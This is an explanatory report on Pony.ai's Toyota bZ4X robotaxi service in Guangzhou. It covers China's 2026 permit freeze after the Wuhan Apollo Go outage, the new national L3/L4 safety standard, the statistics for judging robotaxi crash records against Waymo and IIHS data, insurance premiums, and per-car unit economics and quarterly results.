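The companies hadn't published a fare or the number of bZ4X robotaxis in Nansha when Schock wrote. In January 2024, Pony.ai charged the standard Guangzhou taxi fare for rides in its older driverless cars there, which ran from 8:00 to 22:30. A bZ4X ride may well cost the same, but an old fare for a different model is weak evidence.

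Schock also couldn't establish whether safety staff still rode in the cars. The main evidence that they didn't is Pony.ai's own description of the service as fully driverless.

Monika reports that Toyota's dealer network helps maintain the cars, and that the partners' support system also covers charging and cleaning.

Pony.ai's wider network in Guangzhou is older and larger than the new service. *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* (Qiu, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the company was running a demonstration route between the city centre, Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South railway station. A city regulation that took effect that month encourages pilot areas where self-driving cars share the roads with ordinary traffic, with an emphasis on connecting routes. The regulation may help the bZ4X expand beyond Nansha, but passengers can't necessarily take a bZ4X to the airport just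 because Pony.ai has a route there.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, between the bZ4X's factory debut and its public launch, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, in central China. They stranded passengers and disrupted traffic, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Smy, in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, gives the number as around 100 and adds that the cars were stuck for hours.

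Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause of the outage. Baidu hadn't commented when Bloomberg reported it. The fault was probably in something the cars shared, such as a software update, a data connection or a central server, because that many cars are unlikely to break down independently at the same time.

Each car may have stopped as designed when it couldn't continue, but 100 stopped cars can block the roads that recovery crews need to reach them. Ten crews, each taking 20 minutes per car, would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars and about 33 hours to clear 1,000.

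Shanghai's rules require an operator to send staff within 15 minutes if a driverless car in a test or trial can't continue. That is reasonable for one car, but it is hard to plan for 100 cars failing at once, because the operator would need a very large crew on standby. The rules date from October 2026, but Shanghai was due to replace its old ones then anyway, so the outage may not have influenced them.

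### The freeze on new permits

In early April, the industry ministry and two other agencies met officials from cities with self-driving pilots. They told local governments to review their own programmes and monitor safety more closely. Bloomberg reported later that month that China had since stopped issuing new Level 4 permits. The freeze reportedly prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Apollo Go also had to suspend its service in Wuhan.

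Bloomberg's information came from unnamed people. Reuters couldn't immediately verify it, according to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The ministries didn't respond. Pony.ai replied that its services in the four Tier 1 cities were running normally and its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were on schedule, but it neither confirmed nor denied a freeze on permits.

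Regulators resumed issuing permits in July, again according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), dated 24 July, reports that regulators completed their industry-wide review in late June and that permits were gradually returning in some cities. One of the first went to the self-driving company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had been posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

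Neither the government nor Baidu had published the cause of the outage by then, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the review had found a fault specific to Baidu or a weakness that Pony.ai's cars share.

There is no direct evidence that the freeze delayed the bZ4X. The model had its road-test permit by 24 April, so it could have been on the road throughout the freeze. The freeze may have held up its next permissions, which would be consistent with the bZ4X taking roughly two months longer than the GAC car. But Toyota's own checks or a slower production start could explain that gap equally well, and neither partner has blamed the freeze.

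### Are such freezes a good idea?

China had paused permits before for a different reason. Wuhan residents protested in 2024 because they feared Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) covered the same worry that August. According to The Star, regulators froze approvals late that year for several months to calm the public, and resumed them in early 2025.

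The safety case for the 2026 freeze on new permits is fairly strong, at least for its first few weeks. A shared fault can stop a whole fleet, so each additional car makes a repeat more disruptive. Until investigators know the cause, they can't rule out the same weakness in other companies' cars. The freeze limits the disruption from a repeat without taking a working service away from passengers.

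But a freeze on new permits leaves cars with the same fault on the road. It also hurts companies whose cars kept running. Newcomers with no existing permits are hit hardest, while Pony.ai's fleet kept growing.

Secrecy adds to the harm of the freeze because a company can't plan production without knowing the conditions for lifting it or when it will end. WeRide made this point indirectly in July when it welcomed "a clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment". A short freeze followed by a public finding would have been easier to defend than one of about three months with no published explanation.

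The argument for freezing permits to protect jobs is that it gives people time to adjust. A driver who has borrowed money to buy a taxi can't change jobs in a month, and public anger could lead to harsher restrictions later. However, a pause of a few months does little for that driver unless the government uses it to arrange retraining or financial support. It is also unclear what would have to change before permits resumed, because there is no technical fault to fix.

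### The national safety standard from July 2027

A national safety standard will soon supplement city permits. On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking.

China's mandatory national standard for L3 and L4 autonomous driving systems requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The standard also sets requirements for particular driving situations and for when and how a car must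 bring itself to a safe stop.

Assessors first review how the manufacturer manages safety, from design to years after the sale. They then examine the file of evidence that the system is safe. Finally, an independent testing organisation tries to confirm that evidence in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads.

The file matters most for rare dangers. A track test can show whether a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in the rain, but it isn't practical to run enough of these tests to measure how often the car would hit a real one. Assessors therefore have to judge whether the manufacturer's simulations and road data are good enough, which is much harder than marking a test as passed or failed.

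The standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), which gives no details. Strict requirements might resemble those some cities already set. For driverless tests and demonstrations, Shanghai requires one remote safety officer per car by default and never allows fewer than one for every three cars. Jiangmen also requires at least one for every three.

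Pony.ai's target of one remote assistant for every 30 cars doesn't necessarily conflict with Shanghai's limit of one safety officer for every three. Pony.ai may have been describing its commercial service, and a safety officer who monitors cars may have a different job from an assistant who answers requests. But if a city applied the one-to-three limit to paid service, 100 cars would need 34 people on duty, instead of the four needed under Pony.ai's target.

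### What the standard means for existing models

The industry ministry will enforce the standard through type approval, meaning it must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. SESEC, which advises European companies on Chinese standards, doesn't explain how the rules treat models already in use.

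Manufacturers generally can't make or sell products that fail a mandatory standard. A bZ4X built after 1 July 2027 would therefore have to comply, unless the ministry allows existing models more time. It may, since it applied recent standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates only to models newly seeking approval. Most of the 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis planned for 2026 should be built well before the deadline.

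Cars already on the road are less likely to need a new type approval, but cities could make compliance a condition of their permits. Shanghai already requires robotaxis in commercial service to be in the industry ministry's catalogue of approved vehicles.

Passing may also be more complicated for the bZ4X than for a robotaxi from a company that makes both the car and its software. The standard makes the manufacturer responsible for safety over the car's whole life. GAC Toyota builds the bZ4X, but much of the evidence would have to come from Pony.ai, including the simulations behind its driving model. The two companies would need to agree on how much evidence to share and who is responsible for any gaps in it.

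The draft traffic law raises a similar problem. When a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the penalty unless it could prove that the self-driving function wasn't involved. If the law passes in that form, GAC Toyota could have to deal with the penalty when Pony.ai's software drives a car through a red light.

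## The evidence on safety

At the launch of its Gen-7 cars in April 2025, Pony.ai claimed that its driverless fleet was ten times safer than human drivers, but it did not give a crash count, a distance, or a description of the drivers and roads it compared. Gabriella reported that the fleet had by then spent 500,000 hours on the road with no driver.

Without those details, "ten times safer" is hard to interpret. Suppose Pony.ai's cars and human drivers each had 20 crashes over the same distance, and Pony.ai's cars caused two of theirs. Counting only the crashes its cars caused, but all of the human drivers' crashes, would make its cars look ten times safer even though both groups crashed equally often. There is no sign that Pony.ai did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

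Pony.ai's newer claims are vaguer. The company wrote in *Pony.ai at Auto China 2026* (2026) that its safety "can surpass human drivers", and in *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* that it was "meaningfully above human drivers". By November it was describing a steadily improving safety record, but the only figures it gave as evidence were insurance premiums.

The total distance Pony.ai publishes passed 100 million kilometres in August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Global Autonomous Driving Mileage Tops 100 Million Kilometers* (2026). That total combines testing with commercial operation, and the company runs both taxis and trucks, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate for driverless taxis.

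Developers used to report how far a car drove before a person had to take over. Leo Wang, Pony.ai's finance chief, told Longport that this measure is irrelevant once there is no driver, which is fair. He also said that the accident rate falls as scale increases. A larger fleet produces more data, but it will also have more crashes, and its crash rate falls only if the cars drive better.

### What a fair comparison needs

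Crash rates differ greatly from place to place. Waymo estimates on its *Safety Impact* web page that human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. An ordinary Phoenix driver would therefore look 71% safer than one in San Francisco without being any better at driving. So a fair test of the bZ4X in Nansha would use crash rates from Nansha's roads.

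A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers also needs the same definition of a crash. Until 2025, US rules required self-driving companies to report damage as minor as a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report a dented door. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads. Its researchers estimated that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

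A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, not the number of crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the lower figure would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

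### What a record of zero crashes can show

A fleet with no crashes of a given kind may have been lucky. If such crashes happen at a steady rate of *r* per million kilometres, the chance of having none in *n* million kilometres is *e*^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* million kilometres with no such crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per million kilometres. For 10 million kilometres, the bound is about 0.3 per million, or one crash every 3.3 million kilometres.

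Pony.ai's 500,000 hours would come to 10 million kilometres at an average of 20 km/h. A perfect record over that distance would be stronger evidence of safety for some types of crash than for others. The table uses Waymo's estimates of human drivers' crash rates in the American cities where it operates, converted to kilometres. Chinese rates may be quite different.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million km | Expected in 10 million km | What zero crashes would show |
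|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.3 | 23 | At least about 8 times safer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.13 | 1.3 | Not even that the fleet matches human drivers |

In the second row, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 27% chance of driving 10 million kilometres without a serious crash. A fleet would need to drive about 230 million kilometres without a serious crash to show that it was ten times safer than human drivers on this measure. That is more than twice the total distance that Pony.ai announced in August, which included its trucks and tests.

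A single crash raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The rule also assumes the crash rate stays constant, but Pony.ai keeps retraining its software and has changed its cars, so kilometres driven by its older Lexus cars are weak evidence about the bZ4X. A hundred bZ4X robotaxis, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would take 500 days to cover 10 million kilometres.

### Waymo's crash record

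Waymo's data are much stronger. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with nobody at the wheel. They had been in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. They had been in about 183 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected for human drivers. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

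Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US law requires it to file. It calculates the crash rates of human drivers from police records and traffic data for the same areas, leaving out motorways, and raises the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Anyone can download the mileage and the report number of each crash and repeat the calculation.

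This is still a company's analysis of its own product, which makes the IIHS study valuable. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the car wasn't driving itself, then kept only crashes serious enough for a person to report. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

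With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains little of the gap. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

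Outsiders can also check individual crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, not the software.

The data have gaps. Waymo can't adjust the human crash rates for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and its cities get little snow. There is also too little driving to compare death rates reliably. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the evidence was inadequate and that there were better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The IIHS study, published six months later, answers much of the first objection for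 Waymo, though not for deaths. Crash data can't settle the second objection, which is about priorities.

Crash counts also miss the harm that stopped cars do. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases such as a self-driving car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. The car hit nobody, so it would not add to a crash rate, and neither would most of the cars that stopped in Wuhan.

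### Why Waymo's result says little about Pony.ai

Waymo's crash rate applies only to its own software, cars and roads, so it isn't evidence for the whole industry. Like Waymo, Pony.ai runs Level 4 taxis with lidar, radar and cameras, but it trains its software differently and has its own remote staff and repair arrangements. Guangzhou has far more electric scooters than Phoenix, and its drivers have different habits. Pony.ai had to retrain its own software for Zagreb.

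Other American companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for them either. It counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but those counts don't show which company's cars were safer.

| | Pony.ai, 2025 | Pony.ai, 2026 | Waymo, 2026 | IIHS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events counted | Not given | Not given | Injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments | Crashes a person would probably report |
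| Distance | Not given (500,000 hours) | Not given | 271.3 million miles | About 50 million miles |
| Compared with | "Human drivers" | "Human drivers" | Drivers in the same areas, on similar roads | Drivers in the same cities |
| Can outsiders check it? | No | No | Yes | Largely, from public crash reports and Waymo's mileage |

Pony.ai could improve on this without revealing its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, using only the crash reports that companies file in the US. The method could show, for example, whether an unusual share of Pony.ai's crashes happen during lane changes, though it can't show how often cars crash.

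### What insurers charge

Pony.ai's best public evidence of safety is the price of its insurance. The company wrote in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* that the premium for each Gen-7 car fell by 19% on renewal. This lowered it from about 50% of a human-driven taxi's premium in 2025 to about 40%.

The insurance premium is more informative than a slogan, because an insurer sees the claims and loses money if it charges too little. Taxis are also a sensible comparison, since they do similar work. The lower premium gives some reason to think that Gen-7 cars cost insurers less than human-driven taxis do. It isn't evidence that they are ten times safer, although premiums also cover overheads and so wouldn't fall to a tenth even if claims did.

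The premium can't be converted into a crash rate, because it also depends on what each claim costs and what the policy covers. If robotaxis had 70% fewer claims than taxis but each cost a third more, perhaps because of damaged lidars, the insurer would pay out 40% as much per car. It would also pay out 40% as much if robotaxis had 50% fewer claims and Pony.ai paid a fifth of the cost itself. A company with thousands of cars can also negotiate a discount, and an insurer may accept a thin margin to enter a new market.

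Pony.ai's insurance figure is per car, so the comparison also depends on how far each car drives. If a human-driven taxi covers 400 kilometres a day over two shifts and a robotaxi covers 200, a robotaxi premium that is 40% of the taxi's per car is 80% of the taxi's per kilometre.

The fall from 50% to 40% also doesn't prove that the cars became safer. Insurers often blend a new customer's own claims with a more cautious general estimate, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose Pony.ai's claims cost 30% as much as a taxi's in both years, and the insurer's cautious estimate was 60%. If the insurer gave Pony.ai's record a weight of one-third in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026, the premium would fall from 50% to 40% with no change in the driving. Publishing the number of claims, the distance driven and the main terms of the policy would resolve most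 of this uncertainty.

### Crashes, a fire and lost permits

Regulators' best-known actions against Pony.ai date from 2021 and 2022. On 28 October 2021, one of its cars, driving itself in Fremont, California, hit a road divider and a traffic sign after turning right. In December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to test without a driver, the first time it had suspended such a permit. In March 2022, Pony.ai agreed to recall the software at the request of the federal road safety regulator, which called it the first recall of an automated driving system.

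In May 2022 California also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor their driving records. It had resumed testing with safety drivers there by June 2023. The Fremont crash is weak evidence about Gen-7, which has different hardware and much newer software. The permit was revoked over staff supervision, which new software doesn't fix. But that was more than four years ago, and Pony.ai has since won driverless permits in all four Tier 1 cities.

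On 13 May 2025, a driverless Pony.ai car in Beijing malfunctioned, made an emergency stop, and then caught fire while staff were dealing with it. Nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Chinese robotaxi operator Pony.ai says one of its cars caught fire* (2025) noted that photos showed a Lexus badge, so this wasn't a Gen-7 car. An unnamed police officer told a Chinese broadcaster that the fire began when someone restarted the engine. Pony.ai was still investigating at the time. The OECD lists the fire in its database of AI incidents, but its entry, *Pony.ai Robotaxi Fire Incident in Beijing* (2025), is an AI-generated summary with no independent findings.

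A crash in Beijing on 1 June 2026 is better evidence of how Pony.ai's cars drive now. A driverless car had moved partly into the lane to its left when it braked suddenly, and the car behind ran into it. The robotaxi then drove away. The driver behind usually gets the blame in such a crash. But according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *小马智行无人车撞车后直接驶离* (2026), police found Pony.ai's car fully responsible because its lane change had disrupted other traffic.

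Pony.ai replied that nobody was injured and that a remote safety officer knew of the crash when it happened. It said the car had stopped in a safe place, where ground staff took photos and called the police. Leaving a live traffic lane can be sensible, but the other driver could not have known that the car would stop further on. Ifeng reports that China has no clear rules on whether a driverless car should stay at the scene.

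Rear-end crashes are also the type in which Waymo has improved least on human drivers. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96%.

In Shenzhen on 3 October 2026, a passenger suffered minor injuries when their fingers got caught in the door of a Pony.ai car. The company said a companion had closed the door by hand, Ifeng reported the next day. Police watched the full video and ruled it an accident but not a traffic collision, according to Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle?* (2026). The incident should count in a broad measure of passenger safety, but not in a crash rate.

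All three incidents in China drew attention after videos of them spread online. Minor crashes that nobody films may never reach the news, so dividing three incidents by 100 million kilometres would not give a reliable crash rate. The national review after the Wuhan outage doesn't provide one either, because regulators published no safety score. Invezz's *China's self-driving safety review leaves Pony.ai unaffected* (2026) reported that James Peng said in May the review had not affected Pony.ai, but his statement was about the company's business.

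### Testing behaviour before deployment

Measuring safety by waiting for crashes is slow and exposes the public to risk. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent body test how a car behaves before large-scale deployment. The testers wouldn't need access to the company's software.

In the first part, the car faces a series of set situations, such as another car cutting in front of it, at various distances and speeds. Testers skip the versions that are trivial and those in which no driver could avoid a crash. To pass, the car must avoid a collision in every version they try.

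In the second part, the car drives in simulated traffic that contains far more danger than real traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes in one out of every 100 such cut-ins. In realistic traffic, it would crash once in a million encounters. If testers make half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, they can expect five crashes in only 1,000. They then correct for the exaggeration by giving each crash a weight:

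*weight = how often the event happens in real traffic ÷ how often it happens in the test*

Here the weight is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. Five crashes with that weight count as 0.001 of a crash in 1,000 encounters, which is again one crash per million encounters. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Autoware, a free Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. Autoware passed the tests for six of the 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. This result doesn't transfer to Pony.ai any more than Waymo's does.

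The method is good at exposing a bad system, but proving that a very good one is ten times safer than people would be harder. In the driving test, Liu and colleagues assume that if a car passes one version of a situation, it will also pass very similar ones, but a neural network may not be that consistent. The cars that cut in hold a constant speed and don't react, unlike real drivers.

Like PonyWorld, the test depends on realistic simulated traffic, including how often people make mistakes. The researchers make simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. For the bZ4X, they would need data on how people drive, ride scooters and crash in Guangzhou. If the simulation had too few scooters cutting across junctions, the weights couldn't correct for it, because the testers' estimate of the real frequency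 would also be wrong.

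## What a robotaxi costs and earns

A robotaxi has no driver to pay, but it costs more than an ordinary taxi and needs staff to help, charge and clean it. Whether one car makes money on a given day comes down to this sum:

*daily margin = fares − (depreciation + charging + maintenance + remote assistance + insurance + ground staff)*

Depreciation is the price of the car spread over its working life. The calculation covers the car's unit economics, so it leaves out company-wide costs such as research. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that the company also counts parking and network charges.

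### The claims for Guangzhou and Shenzhen

In November 2025 Pony.ai announced that its Gen-7 robotaxis had broken even on this basis in Guangzhou. They did the same in Shenzhen in February 2026, according to the company's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). The last column below is income divided by orders.

| Place and period | Income per car per day | Orders per car per day | Income per order |
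|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, two weeks to 23 November 2025 | RMB 299 | 23 | RMB 13.0 |
| Shenzhen, February 2026 | RMB 338 | 23 | RMB 14.7 |
| Best day in March 2026, apparently in Shenzhen | RMB 394 | 25 | RMB 15.8 |

Income here means fares after discounts and refunds. If the Guangzhou cars broke even on RMB 299 a day, their direct costs averaged no more than that. But Pony.ai hasn't published the amount of any individual cost, so outsiders can't check the total or work out how it would change in another city.

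The Guangzhou figure covers only the first weeks of the Gen-7 service, when some passengers were probably riding out of curiosity. The Shenzhen average is better because it covers a whole month, but that month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when James Peng reported surging demand.

Neither Pony.ai's definition of income nor Wang's list of costs mentions the fees that other companies' apps charge for finding passengers. If half of the Guangzhou orders came through such apps at a 10% fee (both figures are hypothetical), the fees would cost each car about RMB 15 a day, which could make a car that just breaks even lose money.

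Both claims also predate the bZ4X's passenger service, so they describe other Gen-7 models. The bZ4X has the same driving system but a different base car, with its own price, electricity use and repair costs. Pony.ai hasn't published unit economics for the bZ4X.

Peng said in August 2026 that margins per car were still improving, but he gave no new figures. Ifeng pointed out that the third-quarter results in November also left out orders, income and profit per car. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether each car still attracts as many passengers now that the fleet has roughly doubled, from 1,400 cars in April to 2,768 in September.

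### What the car costs

In *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (April 2026), Pony.ai said it expected a complete robotaxi for the Chinese market, including the base car and the driving kit, to cost less than RMB 230,000 in 2027. It noted that a Chinese-built Tesla Model 3 started at a higher price. The comparison slightly favors the robotaxi, because Tesla's price includes its profit, while Pony.ai's figure is a cost.

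The forecast may not cover the bZ4X. Pony.ai applied it to its "2027 Robotaxi" without naming a model, and discussed the Toyota separately. The figure could be an average for the three Gen-7 cars or the cost of the cheapest one. Even if it includes the bZ4X, it is for 2027, and the first 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis were due in 2026.

Pony.ai says the parts for kits built in 2026 cost 20% less than those for 2025 kits. Together with the earlier 70% cut, that would make them 76% cheaper than the previous generation's parts. Wang said in March that Pony.ai had secured its memory chips before a shortage drove up prices, so he expected little effect on the cost of the 2026 cars.

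### A worked example

Tiancheng Lou said on the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that a typical ride-hailing car drives about 300 kilometres a day. If a robotaxi does the same and lasts for its 600,000-kilometre design life, it works for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If it costs RMB 230,000 and is worth nothing at the end, it loses an average of RMB 115 in value each day.

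Pony.ai itself spreads the cost of a Gen-7 car over six years, which would give RMB 105 a day. The two methods give nearly the same result at 300 kilometres a day, but their results differ more if the car drives much more or much less.

The other costs in this example are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large Chinese city.

| Direct cost | Assumption | RMB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | RMB 230,000 over 2,000 days | 115 |
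| Charging | 54 kilowatt-hours at RMB 0.80 each | 43 |
| Remote assistance and ground staff | Ten employees per 100 cars, each costing RMB 10,000 a month | 33 |
| Maintenance | RMB 0.10 per kilometre | 30 |
| Insurance | RMB 8,000 a year | 22 |
| Parking and network | RMB 15 a day | 15 |
| **Total** | | **258** |

With the Guangzhou income of RMB 299 a day, this car would make RMB 41 a day, or about RMB 15,000 a year. This estimate assumes more staff per car than Lou's figure of three people per 100 cars, which would raise the daily margin to RMB 64.

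The margin is small compared with the income, so modest changes can wipe it out.

| What changes | Income | Direct costs | Daily margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 299 | 258 | +41 |
| 15 trips instead of 23, same distance | 195 | 258 | −63 |
| Electricity at RMB 1.60 instead of RMB 0.80 | 299 | 301 | −2 |
| Both of these | 195 | 301 | −106 |
| The car costs RMB 300,000 | 299 | 293 | +6 |

At RMB 13 a trip, the car needs about 20 trips a day to break even. Pony.ai's cars averaged 15 when Chen and Lu interviewed Wang for *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*. The company's app had about 380,000 registered users then and 1.5 million by August 2026.

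A car with fewer passengers could save money by parking between trips. If its daily distance fell in proportion to its trips, to about 196 kilometres, charging would cost RMB 28 a day and maintenance RMB 20. Depreciation would barely change, because the car would take more than eight years to reach 600,000 kilometres at that distance, and Pony.ai writes it off over six. The car would still lose about RMB 28 a day.

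The 300 kilometres may be too high for Pony.ai's cars. Earning RMB 299 over that distance would be about RMB 1 per kilometre, including empty driving, which is low for a taxi in a large Chinese city. If the car made the same 23 trips in 150 kilometres, charging and maintenance would cost RMB 37 less and depreciation over six years RMB 10 less, leaving a margin of RMB 88. Judging the business therefore requires both the income per car and the distance driven.

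### What charging costs

The price of electricity affects the running cost of a robotaxi more than that of most private cars because a robotaxi drives farther each day. In the example, each change of RMB 0.10 per kilowatt-hour changes the daily cost by RMB 5.40, or almost RMB 2,000 a year. An operator can save money by charging at night, when electricity is often cheaper in China and fewer people want rides.

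Charging also takes time, nearly an hour for 54 kilowatt-hours at a 60-kilowatt charger. If the car earns RMB 299 over a 20-hour day, it averages RMB 15 an hour, but an hour in the evening rush could bring in several times that. Queuing for a cheaper charger can therefore lose more in earnings than it saves on electricity.

Pony.ai's cars can park themselves at chargers in ordinary car parks, so the operator doesn't have to rent dedicated depots and can use chargers close to its passengers. But it has to compete with other drivers for those chargers, and it pays the car park's usual rates unless it negotiates a bulk price.

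### How the joint-fleet model works

Under Pony.ai's joint-fleet model, which it calls "joint deployment" in English, a partner buys the robotaxis, so Pony.ai doesn't have to own every car in its fleet. Wang said in August that three companies usually take part. Pony.ai supplies the car and its driving system, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local operator looks after the fleet. In Zagreb, for example, the platform is Uber and the operator is Verne, a Croatian company.

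When Pony.ai sells such a car, it receives the price on delivery. It can then collect a licence fee for the driving system for as long as the car is in use, according to 杨, or take a share of the fares.

Car sales and licence fees affect Pony.ai's accounts very differently. Suppose the company pays RMB 230,000 for a car, sells it to a partner for RMB 250,000 and charges a licence fee of RMB 30 a day. It records RMB 250,000 of revenue on delivery but only RMB 20,000 of profit. It then earns RMB 60,000 in licence fees over 2,000 days, most of it profit. Revenue can therefore grow fast in a quarter with many deliveries, long before most of the profit arrives.

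The partner in this example would make only RMB 1 a day, or RMB 2,000 over the life of a RMB 250,000 car. Its depreciation is RMB 125 a day instead of RMB 115, which cuts the margin from RMB 41 to RMB 31, and the licence fee takes RMB 30 of that. The model works only if cars earn well above break-even, because two companies, and often three, share the margin. This helps explain Pony.ai's interest in European cities, where fares are higher.

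The partner also bears most of the immediate risk of weak demand because it has already paid for the car. If trips fell from 23 to 15 a day, the partner would lose RMB 103 a day on each car, while Pony.ai would keep the sale price and still collect its fixed fee. If Pony.ai took 10% of fares instead of a fixed fee, its daily income per car would fall from about RMB 30 to RMB 20.

Pony.ai can't escape the risk of low ridership for long, though. As Huxiu argues, a partner with half-empty taxis won't order more and may stop paying for licences. Repeat orders would be better evidence for the business model than first orders, because a returning partner has seen what the cars earn.

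### Are bZ4X robotaxis sold this way?

In March 2026, Pony.ai executive Peng said Toyota was the first company to adopt the joint-fleet model and was funding the fleet. Peng expected nearly half of the year's new robotaxis to be Toyotas, and Wang, another Pony.ai executive, expected nearly half to come through the joint-fleet model. If both were right, the bZ4X would make up nearly all of the planned joint fleet.

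Toyota may have been first only under the model's new name. Pony.ai had already announced in November 2025 that two companies had joined what it then called its "asset-light" model, in which other companies buy Gen-7 cars. They were Xihu, a taxi operator in Shenzhen, and Sunlight Mobility, a ride-hailing company.

The Toyota arrangement also differs from the usual one, in which the partner pays Pony.ai. Pony.ai is supposed to pay rent to the joint venture, so it probably bears more of the risk of cars going without passengers than if it had sold them to an independent operator.

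Pony.ai is also funding the venture, with a contribution of about RMB 400 million. At RMB 230,000 each, 1,000 cars would cost RMB 230 million, so that contribution could cover them even if each car cost 70% more. The venture spares Pony.ai from finding new money for these cars in 2026, because Pony.ai had already paid its share in full.

The bZ4X therefore fits Pony.ai's description of the joint-fleet model, but it is a poor example of outside investors taking over the cost and risk. Pony.ai hasn't reported how many bZ4X robotaxis the venture has bought or how much revenue it earned from them.

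### The third quarter of 2026

Pony.ai's revenue grew by 75% in a year, but its operating loss hardly changed. These are the main figures from *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, in millions of US dollars.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi revenue | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| Robotruck revenue | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Intelligent Solutions revenue | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| **Total revenue** | **25.4** | **44.6** |
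| Gross profit | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Operating loss | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| Net loss | 61.6 | 136.3 |
| Free cash outflow | 79.6 | 78.2 |

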